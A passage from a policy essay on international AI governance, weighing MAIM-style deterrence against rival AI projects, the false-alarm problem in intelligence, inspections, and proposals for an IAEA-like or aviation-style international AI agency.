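But under MAIM a state has to know when to act, because it must strike before the rival's project succeeds. A state relying on nuclear deterrence can wait until an enemy has attacked and then retaliate. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, doubt the nuclear comparison partly because states could not be sure how close a rival was to success or whether sabotage would stop it.

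Suppose that 5 per cent of a rival's large AI projects are real attempts at dominance, and that intelligence agencies raise the alarm for 80 per cent of these and, by mistake, for 10 per cent of the others. Only about 30 per cent of alarms would be correct, so a state that acted on every one would mostly attack ordinary projects. If it waited for more evidence, it might act too late. Smaller training runs would make both errors more likely. Bombing a data centre would also not stop a developer that had copied its model elsewhere.

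Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence does not require perfect knowledge or an exact red line. They argue that spies can learn a good deal from staff and from companies with poor security. That is plausible today, but companies need better security to keep criminals and hostile states from stealing their models, and better security would also reduce what spies can learn.

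*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends more transparency, including AI-assisted inspections. It also recommends building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections could prevent attacks based on false alarms, but a rival would also learn where the chips were and how to disable them. Each side would therefore have to believe that the other wanted to prevent dominance and not just to keep its own lead. Inspections on these terms would require most of what a treaty requires. Rendall and colleagues also warn that fear of a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis", even if the fear was unjustified.

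### An atomic energy agency for AI?

In May 2023, Sam Altman and two other OpenAI leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful AI projects. This agency would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment.

An agency of this kind could do several things that two rivals would find hard to do alone. It could employ inspectors from neutral countries, keep sensitive findings confidential and build expertise between crises. It could also use the same secret test for everyone, which would make results such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves comparable.

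The nuclear comparison is weakest on what inspectors would count. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and aims to detect within a month if that much goes missing in its most usable form. Stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts, but copying an AI model leaves the original in place, and the copy can reach another country in hours. Chips are more like plutonium, but they have far more civilian uses, so tracking them would affect much more of the economy.

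Inspecting AI also differs politically from inspecting nuclear programs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries that have renounced nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France kept theirs and let inspectors into only the civilian sites they choose. An AI agency would have to inspect the United States and China first, because they have the most advanced developers. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report violations to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

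Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose regulating AI on the model of civil aviation. An international body would certify that each country properly regulated its developers, and members would restrict trade in AI chips and products with countries that failed certification. The body would not need to inspect every company, and the trade restrictions would give countries a reason to join, as in the Montreal Protocol. This would work well for smaller countries that import their chips. It would put less pressure on China as it learns to make its own chips, and the proposal does not cover military AI.

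A less ambitious agency could begin by testing monitoring devices and agreeing on how to measure models, without the power to limit those models. Government institutes in several countries already run joint tests through an international network set up in 2024, but China is not a member. The IAEA gained its powers in stages. It opened in 1957, began its system of full inspections in the early 1970s, and gained stronger powers to look for undeclared sites only in 1997, after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme. Hassabis and Amodei expected human-level AI within one to ten years. If they are right, an AI agency would have far less time than the IAEA had to learn from its failures.
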